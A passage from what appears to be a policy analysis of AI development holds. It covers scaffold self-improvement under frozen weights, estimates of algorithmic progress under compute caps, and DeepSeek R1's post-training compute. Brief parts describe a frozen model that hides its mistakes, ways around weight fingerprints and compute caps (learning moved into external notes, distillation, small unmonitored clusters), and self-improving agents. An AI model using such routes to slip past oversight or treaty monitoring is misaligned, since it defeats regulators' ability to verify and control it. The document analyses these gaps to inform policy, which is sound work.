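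2. Another AI model reads the records of that version's failed tasks and proposes one improvement.
3. The agent writes the improvement into its own code.
4. The system tests the new version and keeps it if it can still edit code.

The agents learned to edit parts of files instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best one. The model that powered them on the main benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

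For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran one version in which the original agent made all the changes and another that kept only the latest agent. Each cost about $10,000 and ended with a lower score. In the first, gains tapered off quickly, which suggests the improved agents were also better at improving themselves.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs to solve a particular problem. A user supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models with fixed weights propose edits, the system scores the results, and the best programs go into the prompts for the next round. Thousands of model outputs are typically enough, though evaluating a single candidate can use around 100 hours of computing. The system did clearly worse when the models started from the same initial program every time instead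 of building on earlier results.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 open mathematics problems and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the established method. The fixed models thus produced new results, but only on problems where a program could score each attempt.

Much of the work of building better AI fits that description. AlphaEvolve sped up an important operation in Gemini's training by 23% on average, which cut total training time by 1%. Its scheduling rule also recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Under a freeze on weights, the recovered computing could run more AI researchers at once. The faster training would have to wait until the hold ended, when the company could use it along with everything else it had saved up. So this kind of search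 may help capability research more than it helps the parts of alignment research that are hardest to check.

By 2026, researchers could automate much of the design of scaffolds (often called harnesses). Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, gave a coding agent the code, scores and full records of every scaffold it had tried, then asked it to write better ones. A typical search tested about 60 scaffolds in a few hours. *StarHarness* (2026) reports a similar search with GPT-5.4 and later tests of the resulting scaffold on other models. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) gives a search agent's results on questions that the developers had kept out of the design process.

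| Experiment | Frozen model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench (subset) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | o3-mini | Polyglot, programming in several languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Lee and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | TerminalBench-2, long computer tasks | 74.7% | 76.4% |
| Lee and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | TerminalBench-2 | 33.7% | 37.6% |
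| *StarHarness* | GPT-5.5 | ITBench, IT operations | 50.8% | 78.7% |
| *StarHarness* | GPT-5.5 | EnterpriseOps-Gym, business tasks | 37.8% | 48.5% |
| *Pistis Technical Report* | Pistis-27B-Agentic | VDR-testmini, search questions | 26.8% | 28.6% |

The gains range from under 2 percentage points to 30, and much of the difference probably comes from the starting point. Zhang and colleagues deliberately began with a bare agent, so part of their gain only matched what existing scaffolds already achieved. The "before" scores for TerminalBench-2 come from a scaffold that engineers had tuned by hand for that benchmark, where many teams compete. Opus 4.6 gained one or two tasks out of 89 there, and the search used the same 89 tasks as the final test.

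A company entering a hold would already have good scaffolds for programming, so its gains there might look like those on TerminalBench-2. It may have put less work into scaffolds for alignment research, so those could have more room for improvement.

Better scaffolds also transfer easily between models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the score of the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. On ITBench, GPT-5.4-mini with the new scaffold scored 79.4%, well above the larger GPT-5.5 with the ordinary one. During a hold, a team could develop a scaffold on a cheap or openly released model and use it with a frozen frontier model. A regulator's ranking of frozen models by ability might be out of date within weeks.

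### New abilities or better use of old ones

Careful testing at the start of the hold could reveal most of the eventual gain from a better scaffold if the scaffold only makes the model more reliable at things it could already do. Those tests are less useful for predicting later gains if the scaffold gives the model new abilities.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tried to separate the two by giving each system many attempts at a task. If the old system solves a task even once in 64 attempts, the task was already within its reach. They used a search like Meta-Harness to improve the scaffold of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, on several tests. In one of these, LawBench, the model must name the criminal charges that fit a case.

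With one attempt, the improved system gained 25 percentage points and beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which used the original scaffold, by 16. But the larger model caught up at 11 attempts, and at 64 it led 60% to 56%. The original small system had solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once in 64 attempts. The improved one solved 49 of those and 7 others. The 49 shared tasks accounted for 21 of the 25 points gained, so most of the improvement on this test came from more reliably solving tasks that the original system sometimes solved.

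The results look different when a model can gather information. One question in HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles, was who produced the film *Blow Out*. The old scaffold repeated the question as its second search query and missed the relevant article in all 128 attempts. The new one searched for a name it had just found, and the system answered correctly in 122 of 128 attempts. On the hard tasks in AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the old scaffold solved 82.5% at least once in 128 attempts. One improved scaffold raised that share to 88.9% and another to 92.1%. The same model with the old scaffold also reached 92.1% when it reasoned for longer.

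On one reading, the weights already contained nearly all of this ability. The model could recognise the producer's name as soon as it saw the right article, and on AppWorld extra thinking worked as well as the best new scaffold. On the hard HotpotQA questions, the improved scaffolds added almost nothing to what the model could solve in 128 attempts, while a larger model solved more. If so, creep under fixed weights occurs but is limited, and regulators can anticipate much of it by testing with strong scaffolds and many attempts before the hold begins.

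The other reading is that reliability is itself an important ability. Suppose a system must get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it finishes the task about 11% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time. Greater reliability on old tasks can therefore make much longer tasks practical, including ones a regulator would worry about.

The experiments support the first reading for short questions, where the larger model keeps its advantage. The second reading seems more accurate for agents that work for hours with tools. A user who cannot check answers gains little from a system that succeeds once in 64 attempts and much more from one that is usually right.

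### How far the gains could go

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that gains must eventually shrink if the quality of the work has a maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, a system that starts at 0.6 can gain at most 0.4, no matter how many rounds of improvement it goes through. They also assume that each set of weights has a ceiling that no scaffold can exceed. Under that assumption, rewriting the scaffold could keep improving the system until it reached the ceiling, but only changing the model could raise the ceiling.

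This argument does not establish how high the ceiling is or how quickly a system would approach it. In their own test, agents revised their work on 55 programming tasks. The average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 for a Claude Sonnet model, and from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 for the weaker Haiku. But the tasks still unsolved in later rounds were also the harder ones. The team also measured how much code programmers changed over a work session, and the amount declined in the same pattern before AI tools as it did in AI-assisted work, so the data cannot show that frozen weights caused the slowdown.

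They propose a better experiment but did not run it. Researchers would keep the model fixed, give it new tools one at a time, and measure whether it can solve more tasks when allowed many attempts. The AppWorld experiment is close to this, and its results suggest that the model can solve more tasks with new tools, at least up to the level that longer reasoning also reaches.

Past experiments may understate how much improvement a hold beginning now would allow, because better models design better scaffolds. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only after coding agents improved around early 2026, and AlphaEvolve also does better with stronger models. The best models of December 2026 are considerably more capable than those that designed the scaffolds in the table. A freeze would stop these models' weights from improving, but the models could still improve their own scaffolds,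 as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

### What a freeze on weights gives up

Scaffold search cannot always replace training. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) compared the two on small Qwen models with 2 or 4 billion weights. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, improving only the scaffold matched the best result from training, with far fewer trial runs. In mathematics, scaffold search achieved almost nothing at first, but it worked after the team had trained the model a little. Alternating between scaffold search and training beat either one alone by 8 to 24 percentage points across search, mathematics and chess. A freeze on weights may therefore limit improvement much more in some fields than in others.

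The freeze also prevents researchers from training a model to correct its flaws. If they discover that a frozen model hides its mistakes, they can change its instructions, filter its outputs, have another model review its work or withdraw it. But the tendency remains in the weights and may reappear in a situation that none of these measures covers. This is a serious drawback for a hold that relies on the same model to do alignment research, perhaps for years.

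Many proposed alignment methods are ways of training a model, so testing them on a frontier model means changing its weights. Researchers could experiment on smaller models instead, but they would not know whether the results would carry over. An exemption for safety experiments and repairs would solve much of this problem, but inspectors could no longer rely on comparing fingerprints alone and would have to judge what each change had taught the model.

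This rule would prohibit continual learning, in which a system updates its weights from experience as people use it. A company would have to switch the learning off to keep such a system in service. The system could still build up notes and tools outside its weights. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, an agent that develops its own tools while it repairs software. A freeze on weights gives developers a strong reason to move as much learning as possible into such tools and notes, where the fingerprint would not show it.

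## Capped pretraining compute: estimates of what the same compute buys each year

A cap on pretraining compute is looser than a freeze on weights. Developers may keep training new models as long as no model's first training stage uses more than a stated number of FLOP. Proposals usually cap FLOP because developers can calculate the total before training starts, from the number of weights and tokens, but can't calculate capability in advance.

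Large training runs are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues consider their treaty's limits enforceable because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Governments can trace chip sales and monitor power consumption. But they acknowledge that models trained at the draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP will become more capable, perhaps much more, as methods and data improve. Estimates of this improvement range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

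### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

The simplest method is to find two models of similar ability and compare their training compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed would fall about 40-fold in a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it uses more compute to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

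Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, used this pair to check a broader estimate in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average, but individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that such a spread makes the method unreliable, but agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress.

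Another method fits one equation to many models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*,

where *C* is capability, *F* is training FLOP, *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The three families gave quite different values of *k*, and the resulting estimates run from no progress at all to 50-fold a year.

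The threefold figure that MIRI's draft uses comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper also led by Anson Ho that covers only pretraining from 2012 to 2023. Its model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the estimate may not separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, Ho accepts that true progress could therefore be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is still about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

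### Whether the gains depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual inventions behind these figures. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested made a model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older network design that the Transformer replaced from 2017 onwards. Adding published estimates for other improvements still gave a total below 100-fold, compared with the 2024 paper's estimate of 22,000-fold for the period.

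Much of the gap could come from scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to early Transformers and another 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and data. Together, these two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

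Suppose a company adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only trained larger versions of it. Its methods would seem to improve every year when measured against an LSTM of the same size, although the company had invented nothing since 2018. A fixed compute cap would end this kind of progress. The cap could also prevent some discoveries, because a method that works well only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test. A literature review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

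However, their extrapolation is very long. The experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP (below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs), while frontier models in 2023 used well over 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year before its article even though training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effect of data directly. They combined training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Using both reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. This probably understates progress at the frontier, because the experiments were small and left out synthetic data and post-training. But data quality may matter less for large models,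 which have capacity to spare.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) makes a similarly low estimate for the learning algorithm alone. Apart from the Transformer itself, he estimates that improvements since 2018 amount to less than tenfold, or around 30% a year. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, which is about 2.5-fold a year.

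| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper led by Ho | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Frontier models, mostly pretraining | 6-fold |
| Scher | Matching scores that earlier models had reached, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI (2026) | All training, best guess | 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1-fold |
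| Patel and Han | Pretraining in small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |

Which rate matters for a hold depends on where the cap is. A developer capped at the frontier has to find methods that produce a better model than any that exists, without the gains from scale. The lower estimates seem more relevant there. If the cap is well below the frontier, as in the MIRI draft, developers first have to match the old models. They can do this much faster, partly because they already know what works and can train new models on the old models' outputs.

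### What a fixed cap is worth after three years

Suppose a treaty caps pretraining at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what required 3³ = 27 times as much at the start, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. To keep effective compute constant, the authorities would have to divide the cap by 27, to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. If they kept lowering it at the same rate, the cap would reach 10²² FLOP ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2, years after the start.

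The next table repeats the calculation at a slower and a faster rate. Its last column converts the extra effective compute into capability using Ho and colleagues' equation.

| Yearly rate | Effective compute of a fixed cap after 3 years | Cap that keeps effective compute constant | Time until that cap reaches 10²² FLOP | Capability gained under the fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²³ | 10.2 years | 0.23 units |
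| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years | 0.55 units |
| 10-fold | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 2 years | 1.16 units |

For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, and the frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year in 2025. At the threefold rate, models at the cap would take three years to gain what the frontier had been gaining in one. At the tenfold rate, they would gain twice as much in the same time. The conversion is rough because the estimate of *k* is based on only twelve models.

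Under the MIRI draft, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100 chips could finish a 10²² FLOP run in about a week without approval. Once the constant-effect cap falls to this level, such a cluster can train what once took 10²⁴ FLOP. After three years at the tenfold rate, it could do so in less than a day. A compute cap is attractive because inspectors can see the machines that would break it, and it gradually loses that advantage.

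### When a smaller run gives a better model

OpenAI's 2025 models show that capability can rise while pretraining compute falls. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, according to the news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

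OpenAI concentrated on post-training for GPT-5 instead of scaling up pretraining. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques for training models to reason let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by cutting pretraining to $20 million and still spending $2 million on post-training. A cap set between the pretraining compute of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, the better model.

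The total cost of development probably did not fall. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and much of that spending is for experiments. Under a cap on each model's pretraining compute, a company could still run as many smaller experiments as its chips allow.

Epoch AI expected this reversal to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It suggested that OpenAI chose a smaller model partly because competition left too little time to test the new techniques on a larger one. During a hold, companies would have years to refine post-training for models at the cap.

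Other comparisons hold compute or performance constant. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad knowledge test. Training nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, cost $73 in early 2026, whereas training GPT-2 had cost about $43,000. Byrnes guesses that better data cut the cost by a factor of 8 and better learning algorithms by a factor of 5, and that cheaper hardware and more efficient code account for the rest.

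### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, developers train a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the teacher's training compute. The 3% does not include the compute used to train the teacher, and neither do most published counts of training compute for distilled models.

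Distillation makes a cap below the frontier much weaker. A company could stay within the limit and still train a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing model (the teacher) that took a hundred times as much compute. A regulator could close this gap by adding the teacher's compute to the student's total, but any student of a frontier model would then exceed the cap. Companies would also argue about how to divide the teacher's compute among dozens of students.

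A milder rule would count only the compute that the teacher uses to write the training text. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, so a teacher with 200 billion weights would use about 4 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, or 40% of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap. The company could still use a smaller teacher or choose its examples more carefully.

Ordinary distillation mostly helps weaker models catch up, since the student learns from what the teacher can already do. Epoch AI makes the same point about effective compute, arguing that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't help the largest training runs reach higher ones. But developers can also let the teacher think for a long time and train the student to reach the same answers more quickly. A student with as many weights as the teacher may then perform better with little thinking time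 than the teacher did.

Cheaper models also increase research labour. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell between fivefold and tenfold a year, and it attributes about threefold to better algorithms. If that threefold gain continued each year for three years, the same chips could run 27 times as many copies of equal quality, and companies could run more copies on chips no longer needed for large training runs. Byrnes thinks most of the algorithmic gain comes from distilling ever better frontier models into small ones. If so, the gain would slow once developers had distilled most of what they could from the frozen frontier models.

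### Lowering the cap, restricting research or accepting the creep

One response to algorithmic progress is to lower the cap each year. A fixed schedule is simple and lets companies plan, but someone has to choose the rate. If the schedule assumes threefold progress a year and the true rate is tenfold, effective compute still rises 37-fold in three years. If the true rate is 1.57-fold, effective compute falls to a seventh of its starting value over the same period, and the schedule blocks much harmless work.

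Regulators could instead train a test model each year with the best known methods and adjust the cap according to the result. This would work only if companies disclosed their methods. A company with a secret improvement would benefit from a test that missed it, and the regulator might not find out until the company released a surprisingly good model. Lowering the cap also would not affect existing frontier models, which would remain available as teachers for new models.

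Governments could try to slow algorithmic progress, as the MIRI draft does with its research ban. This might be practical if most progress came from rare new network designs whose benefits appear only at large scale, because the decisive experiments would be large enough to notice. Data improvements are much harder to police. Filtering web pages looks like ordinary engineering, and a thousand experiments of the largest size that Patel and Han used add up to just 10²² FLOP. Patel and Han also cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past data improvements are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. A hold that supplied a large AI workforce would make such a search easy, so a ban would have to cover the work of AIs as well as people.

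The remaining option is to accept some creep, which seems reasonable for a short hold. At the threefold rate, a year under a fixed cap adds about 0.18 units of capability, a third of what the frontier was gaining each year in 2025. If most gains depend on scale, the true figure would be lower. But these are yearly averages, and Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of design. One such change during a hold could add as much capability as several years of expected creep. A regulator who accepts creep up to some point also has to recognise when developers have reached it, and cannot do so by counting FLOP.

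### Chips and methods that pile up

Under a pretraining cap, Karnofsky's warning about the end of a partial ban applies to stockpiled chips as well as methods. Epoch AI noticed a mild version of this in 2025, when training runs had grown slowly while data centre construction continued, which meant that much larger runs could return quickly.

The largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. If the supply of chips keeps up that pace during a three-year hold and methods improve threefold a year, a developer could afterwards train with 125 times as much compute and use it 27 times as efficiently. Effective compute would then be 3,375 times what it was before the hold. By Ho and colleagues' equation, this is a gain of about 1.4 units, or two and a half years of progress at the 2025 pace. Without a hold, developers would have built several generations of models in between, and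 researchers could have tested their safety methods on each. The first large run after the hold might fall short of this estimate, because methods that work at small scale often fail at a larger one.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, makes a related criticism of Plan A in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Plan A limits capability rather than pretraining compute, but it too lets chips accumulate. Davidson calculates that the world's AI compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year could therefore take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, or less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

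Unused methods would make this worse. Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms, including those the authorities then ban, so a country that broke the agreement could adopt all the banned methods at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try. According to Davidson, how much this matters depends on how dangerous AI development would be without the plan. If catastrophe is almost certain anyway, a faster explosion adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a new danger.

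Plan A's response to Davidson's criticism is "mutually assured compute destruction". American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, within reach of the rival's forces, and the chips would need regular permission from the rival to keep running. If one side broke the agreement, the other could destroy its data centres before it gained much. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, accepts that building so many data centres is a good idea only if verification and this threat are both reliable and rapid scaling brings large benefits.

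Davidson doubts that the threat would be reliable. Inspectors might need days to confirm a violation, and by then the explosion could be over or the violator could have copied its weights elsewhere. The other side might also decide not to act. Under nuclear deterrence, each country holds back because an attack would bring retaliation, but Plan A requires a country to attack even though it would lose its own data centres in return. To stop the violator from rebuilding, the attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy.

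As an alternative, Davidson suggests starting with a ban on new chips and chip factories, while letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could relax the ban later, but would find it very hard to get rid of thousands of valuable data centres. However, better algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and Davidson accepts that gaining capability through more compute is probably safer, because developers can use models whose reasoning people can read. A ban on chips would also limit how many AI researchers could work during the hold. A compromise for a pretraining cap would be to let chip production grow only as fast as alignment researchers can use the extra AI copies, and to raise the cap in small steps at the end of the hold. The steps would help only if the authority that sets them still exists then.

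## Capped post-training: models retrained from the same base

Under a cap on pretraining, developers can still retrain the base models they have. A cap on post-training would limit that retraining. The best evidence on how much retraining matters comes from pairs of models that share a pretrained base but differ in their later training. The best-documented pair is from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

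### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Its base network, V3-Base, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model made from the same base, and described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The main technique was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek first applied it directly to V3-Base, in an experiment called R1-Zero that ran for 10,400 steps. Each step worked like this:

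1. The system picked 32 questions with checkable answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, including its reasoning.
3. A program rewarded each answer for being correct and for following the required format.
4. The system compared each reward *r* with those of the other answers to the same question, using *a* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.
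5. Training shifted the weights to make answers with a positive *a* more likely and those with a negative *a* less likely.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already sometimes answers correctly.

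DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples of good reasoning. During training, the model began to write longer answers and to check and correct its own work. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added more stages to make R1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning on the result, and had the resulting model write about 600,000 correct solutions. It combined these with 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole set. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

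The next table compares R1 with V3, the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek made from the same base.

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024, competition mathematics | 43.2% | 78.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |
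| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| IF-Eval, following format instructions | 86.1% | 83.3% |

Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the gains in mathematics, because the CNMO 2024 problems appeared after DeepSeek had finished collecting its pretraining data. The table may understate the effect of post-training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that V3 had already gone through some post-training and had partly learned from an earlier version of R1.

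The gain on real software was much smaller. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking each attempt took too long.

### Whether a 10²³ FLOP limit would have allowed R1

DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips to train R1-Zero, 5,000 to create fine-tuning data and 41,000 to train R1. At $2 per GPU-hour, these 147,000 hours cost $294,000, whereas pretraining V3 had cost about $5.3 million. Neither figure includes staff or earlier experiments.

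Compute in FLOP is the chip hours multiplied by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed the developer achieves. For reinforcement learning, where chips spend much of their time generating answers, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes a share of 5 to 20%. On that assumption, R1-Zero took 2 to 7 × 10²² FLOP and the whole project roughly 3 × 10²² to 10²³.

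In January 2025, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* had estimated a much higher 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had not yet published how many answers the model wrote at each step, so Epoch AI used 65,536, a figure from DeepSeek's previous work, and named this as the estimate's largest uncertainty. The true number was 512. With the correct number of answers and steps, the same formula gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, though this is probably too low because the answers grew longer late in training.

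| What the regulator counts | Estimated FLOP | Under a limit of 10²³? |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, from the corrected number of answers | 6 × 10²¹ | Yes |
| R1-Zero, from chip hours | 2 to 7 × 10²² | Yes |
| All post-training for R1, from chip hours | 3 × 10²² to 10²³ | Yes, or right at the limit |
| R1-Zero, by the January 2025 estimate | 6.1 × 10²³ | No |

The MIRI draft's post-training limit would therefore very probably have allowed R1, although inspectors would have had to approve any run above 10²² FLOP. The same treaty would have banned V3's pretraining. A regulator relying on the best outside estimate in January 2025 would have reached the wrong answer, so such a cap requires developers to disclose their training records.

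The limit would probably stop more recent frontier runs. OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that the tenfold figure almost certainly refers to the reasoning stage. If o1's reasoning stage needed about as much compute as R1's, o3's took between 3 × 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Converting the gains into training compute

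Researchers had begun to measure such gains before reasoning models existed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the "compute-equivalent gain" in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They take a model trained with compute *C*, improve it, and estimate how much training compute, *C*′, a model would need to perform equally well without the improvement. The gain is *C*′ / *C*. For example, Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

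Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Their survey also includes prompts and scaffolds, which a cap on post-training would not affect, but the improvements below change the weights.

| Improvement | Cost as a share of training compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
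|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | 0.01% | More than 13 on one question-answering test |
| Learning to use several tools (Toolformer) | 0.1% | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates |
| Learning from human preferences (InstructGPT) | 0.31% | More than 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | 2.5% | About 10 on a range of tests |
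| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | 10% | About 5 on science, more than 67 on mathematics |

InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 times the compute is so high because GPT-3 followed instructions badly and more pretraining helped very little with that, so matching InstructGPT by pretraining alone would have taken an enormous amount of compute. The figure does not mean that InstructGPT was as good overall as a model pretrained with that much compute. Davidson and colleagues warn that gains from post-training are often confined to one field, and they have little confidence in any single figure because they worked from other teams' published results.

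Epoch AI later applied the measure to reasoning models. On science and mathematics tests, o1 performed about as well as GPT-4o would have with ten times the pretraining compute, though plausible multipliers ranged from 1 to 100 across models and tests. Data from two Claude models suggest that training and longer thinking each contributed a roughly threefold gain. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

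Ho and colleagues fitted an equation in which a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 0.39 units of capability, about eight months of progress at the 2025 pace. R1's post-training used at most about 3% of V3's pretraining compute. If a hold capped only pretraining, one retraining with that little compute could therefore undo most of a year's delay, at least in fields where a program can check the answers.

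### Whether a fixed base stops improving

A cap on post-training matters less if the gains soon run out anyway. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this with more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the compute used for reinforcement learning, *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* = 1, the model makes 91% of the possible gain at ten times *C*_mid and 99% at a hundred times. A cap at *C*_mid would block half of the gain, while a cap ten times higher would block about 9%.

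In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip hours of a run and correctly predicted its performance at 100,000. A regulator could use such a curve to stop a run before it crossed a ceiling. But the prediction was for mathematics problems like those in the training set, and it is much weaker evidence about new abilities in other fields.

Developers can also raise the ceiling without using more compute. When Khatri and colleagues switched to more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The equation describes one model learning from one fixed set of tasks, so training on a new kind of task can follow a new curve.

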